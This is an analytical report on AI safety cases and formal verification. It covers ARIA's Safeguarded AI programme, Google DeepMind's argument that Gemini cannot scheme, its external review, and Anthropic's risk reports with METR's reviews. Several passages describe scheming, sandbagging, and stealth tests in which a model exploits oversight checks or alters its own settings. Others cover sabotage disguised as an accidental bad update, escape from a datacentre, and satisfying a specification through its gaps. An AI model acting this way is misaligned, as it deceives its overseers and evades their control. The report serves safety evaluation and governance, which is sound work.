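Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. Second, an AI that could carry out a complicated plan to take control would need an accurate picture of the world, so if such an AI is possible, an accurate world model is too. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

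The last reply is the strongest, and it applies equally to a well-written safety case. The first may lead to a guarantee too weak to use. The second is weaker because a dangerous AI has to find only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan. The AI's knowledge might also exist only in a form that nobody can read or audit.

Specifications are just as difficult. If a developer replaces "harm" with something easier to measure, a capable AI may satisfy the measure in ways that defeat its purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues instead sketch a formal definition, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a medical AI prescribes a drug that leaves a patient with a wellbeing of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another drug would have produced 0.8. The choice was harmful if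 the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.3. Choosing the default for every situation may be as controversial as deciding what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their definition as only a starting point.

Some specifications are much easier to write. Engineers could prove that a DNA synthesis machine will not produce certain known sequences, or that a computer will reject anyone without the right password. A whole system may also be easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision for a car, even though nobody can formally define what counts as a pedestrian in its camera images.

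Verification also has theoretical limits. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeeping AI agents. Even so, a gatekeeper that rejects some safe programs can still be useful, provided it doesn't reject too many useful ones.

Drawing on safety engineering, Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout their development, not because test planes didn't crash. They also warn against assessing the components of an AI system separately, since the stages of its development affect one another. Both points matter for guaranteed-safe AI, which can be applied however the developer made the model and often relies on verifying parts separately. A verifier that checks every output could compensate for a badly made model, but only against the dangers its specification covers. If the specification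 left out something important, a valid certificate could become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that reassures people without making the system safer.

### How ARIA's programme changed course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has tried to put guaranteed-safe AI into practice through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was for leading AI models to do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, such as balancing an energy grid. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

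The programme had three strands. Researchers would create languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would apply the results to areas such as clinical trials and telecommunications.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded expectations. He thought general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no team.

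By May 2026 Dalrymple had become an adviser and Nora Ammann had taken over as director. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA therefore moved the £18 million to the software tools and turned to making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also attributes the change to rapid progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Open availability weakens the case for gatekeepers because a gatekeeper around one model does little about the risks from others.

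The programme, due to end in late 2027, now has two strands. Its tools are meant to let large groups of AI agents write and check proofs in parallel while people review the specifications. They should eventually handle systems that combine software, physical processes and neural networks. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which became the foundation of modern databases. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that by September 2026 some theory projects had closed, including one on the learning theory of AI safety, while others continued, including one on certifying AI agents.

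Applications now start with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It has also invited further teams to build secure products for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*, AI will verify these products and a red team will attack them with AI tools. ARIA is right to want both, because an attacker can exploit something the specification leaves out.

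Security is a sensible place to start. An earlier American programme, HACMS, put formally verified software into real machines, including a crewed helicopter, and the software withstood sustained red-team attacks. But the shift to security also makes the newer programme's central question easier. A world model for a firewall has to describe computers and network traffic, whereas one for a general-purpose AI assistant would have to describe nearly everything its users might do. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can help people build trustworthy software, but it would not settle whether anyone can guarantee that such an assistant is safe.

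### Proofs written by AI

The effort required has long been one of the best arguments against formal verification. Verifying seL4, the small operating-system kernel used in HACMS, took 20 person-years. Ammann notes that formal verification has historically scaled poorly to larger systems, and expects AI tools to change that. ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

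If they succeed, AISI's 2024 doubts about whether such methods could scale will look weaker for ordinary software. The doubts will remain for AI models, because the proofs concern code that people can read, and a neural network has no comparable lines of code to reason about. Guaranteed-safe AI can sometimes avoid this difficulty by verifying what the model produces. If an AI writes a program with a valid proof, users can trust that the program has the proved property without knowing how the AI works.

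People who rely on a proof have to know what property it establishes. A proof that a program can never crash with a memory error is valuable, and the specification is easy to reuse because almost no program should have memory errors. But a payroll program that meets this specification could still pay everyone the wrong amount.

Specifications for particular tasks are easy to get wrong. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of names and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof that it does so would be correct. The user also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Dalrymple points out that a proof is harder to cheat on than a set of tests, since it has to cover every case. But it offers no protection if the AI can exploit a gap in the specification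 or write a convenient specification itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose replacing old software with verified versions as one application, but this has a related problem. AI would work out what the old code was meant to do, partly from the code itself. If the code contains a mistake, the AI has to decide whether that behavior was intended. The proposal therefore includes discussing the specification with the people who use the software.

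Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". This seems right, and it means making proofs easier to produce changes a safety reviewer's work more than it reduces it. The reviewer can spend less time checking the reasoning and more time looking for missing requirements. ARIA is funding tools to help with this, for instance by showing people surprising cases that a draft specification allows. Ammann also notes that a regulator who accepts a company's safety case needs good reason to believe the proof is about the system the company is actually running.

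The programme itself makes the unproved assumption that AI can speed up this work without anyone having to trust it blindly. A proof checker can reject a bad proof from a dishonest AI, but it cannot detect misleading advice about what to prove. Ammann lists among the programme's open questions how well alignment methods will hold up as AI improves. Formal verification may therefore reduce the need for alignment research without replacing it.

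### AISI and the Alignment Project

In August 2024, AISI grouped formal and asymptotic proofs in its list of open disputes. It noted that advocates considered such proofs necessary for adequate safety, but that most leading developers did not use them. It also announced upcoming collaborations on guaranteed-safe AI. Its most developed work since then has been on asymptotic proofs, in the debate sketch and the theorem behind it.

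AISI's clearest link with ARIA is the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI leads. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists ARIA among the backers, along with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Amazon Web Services. In a UK government press release, Ammann welcomed the chance to collaborate on mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced AI. The fund has since grown to £30 million, according to MATS's profile of its former head of strategy, *Alex Holness-Tofts*.

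The project offers up to £1 million to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two goals, which are to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that do not try. Among formal topics, the agenda gives most attention to debate and other forms of *scalable oversight*, which means using AI to help people supervise AI. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that other areas are less detailed and aims to bring them up to the same level.

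Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the project, supports its search for provable guarantees because a solution has to be "robust to optimization pressure". Training pushes a model towards whatever earns a reward, so the model tends to find any weakness in the method. Tests only sample a model's behaviour, while a theorem can rule out a whole class of strategies if its conditions hold.

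Guarantees of this sort concern training, so they complement ARIA's work. The debate theorem would give a developer reason to think that a well-trained model answers correctly, and a verified computer system would let it run securely, but neither guarantee implies the other.

Some of AISI's theoretical work may now continue elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate sketch and theorem, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to start a non-profit research organisation. According to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the new organisation wants more confidence that a superintelligent system will be aligned before anyone trains it, and plans to automate much of the research. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* explains that the aim is not necessarily a complete proof of safety. If a theorem showed that one family of training methods fails under certain conditions, companies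 would know what to avoid.

### The sabotage claim as a formal guarantee

One claim in the debate sketch could be written in the form Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Buhl and colleagues argue that effective sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and that the AI agent cannot take that many in one run. The translation below is original to this report.

The world model is the datacentre and the researchers who use it. The specification is that a run contains fewer than Z bad actions, with at least 99.9999% probability. The verifier is the calculation that derives this probability from the agent's error rate.

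The earlier example had 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them bad on average, and a Z of 30. If errors are independent in the world model, the chance of sabotage is about one in five million and the system passes. The system fails if the world model allows any pattern of errors with the same average, because the verifier can then guarantee only that the chance is at most one third. The calculation is rigorous in both cases. This approach makes independence an explicit assumption of the world model, which critics can challenge.

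| Part of the argument | How formal it could be |
|---|---|
| Nothing leaves the datacentre except the finished paper | Largely provable for the software, less so for the hardware |
| The reset erases everything the agent stored | Largely provable |
| Retraining happens after every k steps | Provable for the software that schedules it |
| A run contains at most 1,000 actions | Provable, since software can enforce a limit |
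| The chance of Z bad actions, given an error rate | Provable, but weak unless errors are independent |
| The agent's error rate is 1% | An input from training, with no proof for a real model |
| Errors are independent | Assumed, and doubtful if the model is scheming |
| An action counts as "bad" | Judged, since it depends on whether superhuman research is correct |
| Sabotage takes at least 30 bad actions | Judged |
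| Researchers respond safely to a misleading paper | Judged or assumed |

The isolation of the datacentre is the best candidate for proof, because its specification covers only which information may pass through which connections, not honesty, research or human values. The developer could combine a verified kernel with a verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested in 2025 as a showpiece for ARIA's tools. The physical machines are harder to prove secure, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting hardware physics that the proofs did not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss verifying components down to the physical level and building in detectors for tampering.

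A proof of isolation would help prevent the agent from escaping, a danger that Buhl and colleagues list but do not analyse in detail. Another such danger is malicious code hidden in the agent's work. The developer could require proofs with any code it takes out of the datacentre, but these would rule out only the kinds of malicious behaviour that somebody had specified.

The limit on actions shows how easily a system can meet its specification without being useful or safe. If the developer cut every run to 29 actions, the agent could never take 30 bad ones, so the specification would certainly hold whatever the model's motives. But the agent would be nearly useless, and the system would still be unsafe if the estimate of Z were wrong and a single well-placed false result could mislead the company.

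The researchers' response to a misleading paper is the hardest part to formalise, because nobody has an accurate mathematical model of whether they would repeat the experiment, ignore the paper, or use it to train the company's next model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that where people are too complex to predict, the world model should list possible behaviours and the verifier should check the specification against each one. But if the list includes researchers believing whatever they read, almost any serious error in a paper could lead to disaster, and the verifier would have to reject nearly every paper it could not prove correct.

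The company could make the set smaller with a rule, such as requiring a separate team to reproduce each result without the agent's help before anyone uses it. The world model could then leave out researchers who act on a paper immediately. Software could enforce part of this rule by keeping unapproved results out of the next training run, but it could not stop a researcher from quietly giving up on a better idea after reading a persuasive paper, even one that contains no false statements.

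## Safety arguments written for real models, and what critics say

AI companies now publish safety arguments for models they run. Few follow the layout of AISI's templates, but like the templates, they have to connect test results to a claim about harm. Google DeepMind has published an inability argument about scheming. Anthropic publishes long *risk reports*, which estimate how dangerous its models are and explain why.

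### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

A model schemes if it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In May 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm in this way inside the company. They did not try to show that its aims were good. They argued that it was too bad at scheming to get away with sabotaging code, research or company decisions. The argument has two main claims:

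1. To do severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic *situational awareness*, the ability to work out and use details of its own deployment, and *stealth*, the ability to get around oversight, at the level of the most skilled people.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both claims are true, and the second allows for some error because the model need only lack one of the two abilities. If the company were 80% confident that the model lacked each ability, and the two judgements were independent, it could be 96% confident that the model lacked at least one. But if the two judgements were always wrong together, for instance because of sandbagging, confidence would stay at 80%.

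Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the same tests to a newer model. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks its work. To score well, the model must work out how the checks operate and exploit them. In one situational awareness test, the model must write a long answer, but a setting limits it to short ones, so it can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its own settings.

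Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 stealth tests and 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the relevant *critical capability level*, the point at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company says it allows a safety margin in such decisions but does not say how many of these tests a model would have to solve to reach the level. It also had no explicit criteria for accepting risk from misalignment, because it considered the methods too new.

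The size of the margin is therefore a matter of judgement, and four tests are very few. A model that could solve three-quarters of all such stealth tests would still solve at most one out of four about 5% of the time.

The same report uses a more explicit margin for cyber risk. Google DeepMind sets an *alert threshold* below the critical level, and Gemini 3 Pro crossed it by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the previous generation. It then solved none of 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, so the company concluded that the model was still below the critical level. The threshold worked as intended by prompting a closer look, but the conclusion rested on preliminary results from a new set of tests. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each challenge would fail all 13 about 5% of the time.

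The argument about scheming also affected how Google DeepMind interpreted worrying evidence. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". The company judged that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness.

### An outside review of the scheming argument

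*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of DeepMind's 2025 argument. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on it for three months, working almost entirely from published documents. They applied Assurance 2.0 and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

Their best objection is to the first claim. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling supporting this argument, and offered two counterexamples in which serious damage required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion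 or more. In 2012 an error in Knight Capital's trading software lost the firm over $460 million in 45 minutes.

Both incidents were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. But a model could deliberately submit one damaging update and pass it off as a mistake. It would need to avoid suspicion only until someone approved the update, which is much easier than deceiving its overseers for months.

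The reviewers had to supply their own definition of severe harm because the published argument had none. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android and Search. They did not know which tools the model could use, who would oversee it, or whether the company had used the argument to make a decision or published it only as research. If it was only research, some of their criticisms are too strict, because they judged the argument by the standards of a deployment decision.

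On the second claim, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the conclusion that the model did badly at these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the broader conclusion that it lacked the abilities in real use. The argument also included no proof that the model was not sandbagging.

Safety arguments can also go out of date quickly. Phuong and colleagues expected theirs to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. The review took three months and appeared eleven months after the argument, when Gemini 3 Pro had already replaced the original model. Barrett and colleagues add that developers are trying to improve many of the underlying abilities, because an assistant that understands its situation and plans well is more useful.

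The argument may not even be an inability argument, because it assumes that people are overseeing the model. In a later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest that it was arguably a control argument, and that inability arguments are probably no longer viable for the most capable systems. The cyber template's branch on novel attacks has the same problem.

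### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports cover several dangers and give each a rating such as "very low" or "low". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the reports with access to confidential material.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first such review. METR read both the full and the redacted drafts, and Anthropic answered a checklist about the quality of its evidence, but METR could not publish the answers. METR later acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared five redacted passages and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

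A third review was more critical. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk could still have been as low as Anthropic said. Part of Anthropic's case rested on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

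Anthropic's next report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its *classifiers*, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

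That disclosure casts doubt on the misuse example's assumption that a developer will keep its safeguards working. Anthropic's gap may have been only partial, but it lasted far longer than the three months the example allows for noticing and fixing a complete failure.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. He considers the report moderately good news, provided that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst of it, which readers of the public version cannot check.

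The rating for automated research was the hardest to check. Anthropic rated the risk as low, but its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between strong models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had significantly sped up its internal research but had not yet doubled its pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November and based partly on internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase, with some uncertainty, to AI helping with the research. METR's estimate compares two periods, whereas Anthropic's figure compares research with and without AI, so the two do not directly conflict. But in a separate review that month, METR said that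 the August report had understated the acceleration.

METR could therefore test Anthropic's account against the company's own data, which the reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument could not do. The public could not check METR's work in the same way, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important part of the assessment.

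Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### What companies and laws require

Google DeepMind (2025) said that it reviews a safety case before launching a model that has reached a critical level, and that it was extending this practice to large internal deployments for AI research. Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of these levels, so the practice would not have applied to it.

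In April 2026, Google DeepMind added *tracked capability levels* to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, explains that these levels trigger assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is still below the critical level. The current framework lists stealth and situational awareness as a tracked level, which at least gives the company a reason to act before a model becomes good at both.

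American state laws require less argument. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that from 1 January 2027 New York will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to publish frameworks, but gives them 15 days to report incidents. None of these duties amounts to writing a safety case. The New York law could still help developers write one, because it defines catastrophic harm. Barrett and colleagues give the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

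Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). At present, METR sees confidential evidence only because companies agree to share it.

British regulations have required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992, but AISI has no power to require them from AI companies. It tests the companies' models and is a partner of METR, but it does not appear to have published a review of any company's full safety argument.

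### Justifying a finished model

Feakins, Habli and Morgan object more generally to how AI researchers have used safety cases. Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues recommended safety cases partly because other industries use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this reason applies only if AI researchers also adopt the methods that make safety cases work in those industries. They think most AI safety cases justify a finished model at release, when work on the safety case should have shaped the model from the beginning.

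Critics say these arguments leave out steps that are standard in safety engineering. Safety engineers first identify *hazards*, or potential sources of harm. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the others, and name someone who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A *hazard log* records each hazard and what the organisation is doing about it. For example, Anthropic could have logged gaps in classifier coverage as a hazard and named an engineer to check for them every week.

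Engineers also work from *derived safety requirements*, specific requirements based on an industry's laws and standards. A carmaker can consult an international standard to find out how rigorous its work on a given hazard must be. AI developers have no such standard, but they do publish test results and system cards, which Feakins and colleagues consider a good start towards hazard logging.

Their own worked argument uses Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this goal by hazardous event and develop two examples: deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, separate goals cover controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each goal rests on specific evidence.

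For weapons, they suggest the hazard comes from dangerous information in the training data. The developer cannot remove all of this information, so it also trains the model on human preferences and then trains it to reason about safety before answering. Training on human preferences can make a model flatter its users, and the risk owner may decide to accept that.

This argument covers the model's lifecycle better than the cyber template does, but it has some of the same weaknesses. Addressing two hazards is not enough to establish the top goal, and the evidence comes from published research instead of tests on a particular model. Feakins and colleagues also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer might accept the remainder. At a rate of 1%, a model that carried out a million tasks would scheme in 10,000 of them.

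They propose handling extreme risks under the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle works less well for human extinction, whose severity they say would appear to be infinite. If it were, no finite cost would be disproportionate, and the company could never stop reducing the risk and release the model.

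AISI's work already addresses part of the criticism from Feakins and colleagues. In one of its 2025 examples, a team consults a safety case that colleagues update during development. The debate sketch, which Feakins and colleagues include in their survey, is mainly about how to train the model. Their objection applies much better to the cyber template, which deals only with release. They acknowledge that Hilton and colleagues discuss earlier stages, but find the discussion too brief. They also object that Hilton and colleagues seem to treat a company's safety culture as evidence only for less capable systems, when more dangerous systems need it more.

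Hilton and colleagues list several of the missing pieces as open problems, including which notation to use, what the top claim should be, and how far current training encourages deception. A new field can reasonably leave these open. But AISI cannot make up for the lack of agreed safety requirements by writing more sketches, because regulators, standards bodies and companies have to agree on those requirements.

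Safety cases, like hazard logs, can become paperwork that nobody uses. Barrett and colleagues worry that commercial pressure and AI-written documents are making this more likely, since a document can look coherent even when nobody responsible for the decision understands it. They propose that decision-makers state what they do and do not understand, then take tests of whether they can explain, predict, challenge and revise the argument. They have designed such tests but not yet tried them.

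### Writing to persuade

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a different objection. He thinks asking researchers to argue that a model is safe would harm their judgement, because they would start looking for reasons to believe it. He would prefer companies to publish risk reports that set out the evidence of danger, whether or not the evidence supports release.

His argument depends partly on what he expects companies to do. He doubts that they could make strong safety cases for very capable models within about four years, given how hard it is to secure those models and rule out scheming. He also doubts that a company that failed to make one would stop on its own. If it continued, he argues, an honest estimate of a high risk would be more useful to governments and the public than an unfinished argument for safety. He worries about researchers building tests that could support a safety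 case but would not change anyone's decision if they showed danger.

AISI's approach partly guards against one-sided arguments, since it asks for evidence from skilled attackers and has a red team look for flaws before anyone accepts a case. It also publishes sketches so that critics can attack them. The review of Google DeepMind's argument suggests that this can work, since outsiders working from published documents found serious gaps.

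A red team offers limited protection because it can challenge only what it knows about, and a company that controls the evidence can leave out an embarrassing test. The writer also does most of the thinking before a red team sees the result, so later criticism may not undo the effect of writing the argument on the writer's beliefs.

Feakins and colleagues think that Greenblatt is really criticising badly made safety cases. They say that the process, when done properly, collects evidence about risks throughout development, which is much of what he wants. Joshua Clymer, who led the work on the misuse example, says that working on safety cases improved his understanding of how to reduce risks, but he considers risk reports the better format for now because they take less work and are easier to support politically.

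Anthropic's experience suggests that changing the format does not remove the problem. Its February risk report still argued for a reassuring conclusion that METR found inadequately supported. The August report shows the format's main advantage: the company could raise two ratings and disclose a failure without abandoning an argument for safety. The same flexibility is the format's main weakness, because a company can publish a worse rating and carry on, whereas a safety case that no longer meets its threshold should stop a release.

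### What more proof would change

Proof would help most where critics doubt a safety case's reasoning or its writer's motives. A proof checker accepts only valid steps, however much the writer wants to release the model. Proving that a model was not sandbagging would answer one of the reviewers' main complaints about Google DeepMind's tests. Proof could also help with some ordinary failures. For example, if requests can bypass a classifier and still reach the model, engineers trying to verify that every request is screened would find that the proof fails.

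Greenblatt's objection would still apply to every choice the writer makes before the proof begins. A company that wanted a reassuring answer could define severe harm narrowly or leave a hazard out of the world model. A proof that Gemini lacked exceptional stealth would not have answered the CrowdStrike example, because the reviewers' point was that a model might not need stealth.

Using more formal proof would make the missing hazard logs and safety requirements more important, because a developer cannot prove anything about a hazard it has not identified. The complaint about finished models would be easier to answer if the proof concerned training, as in the debate sketch, because the developer would have to design the training to meet the theorem's conditions.

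Proof would do little about confidential evidence on how fast a company's research is moving, because that speed has to be measured. It also wouldn't make a company act on bad news. If a developer fails to prove that its model is safe and releases it anyway, the remedy has to come from the developer's own rules, a regulator or the law.
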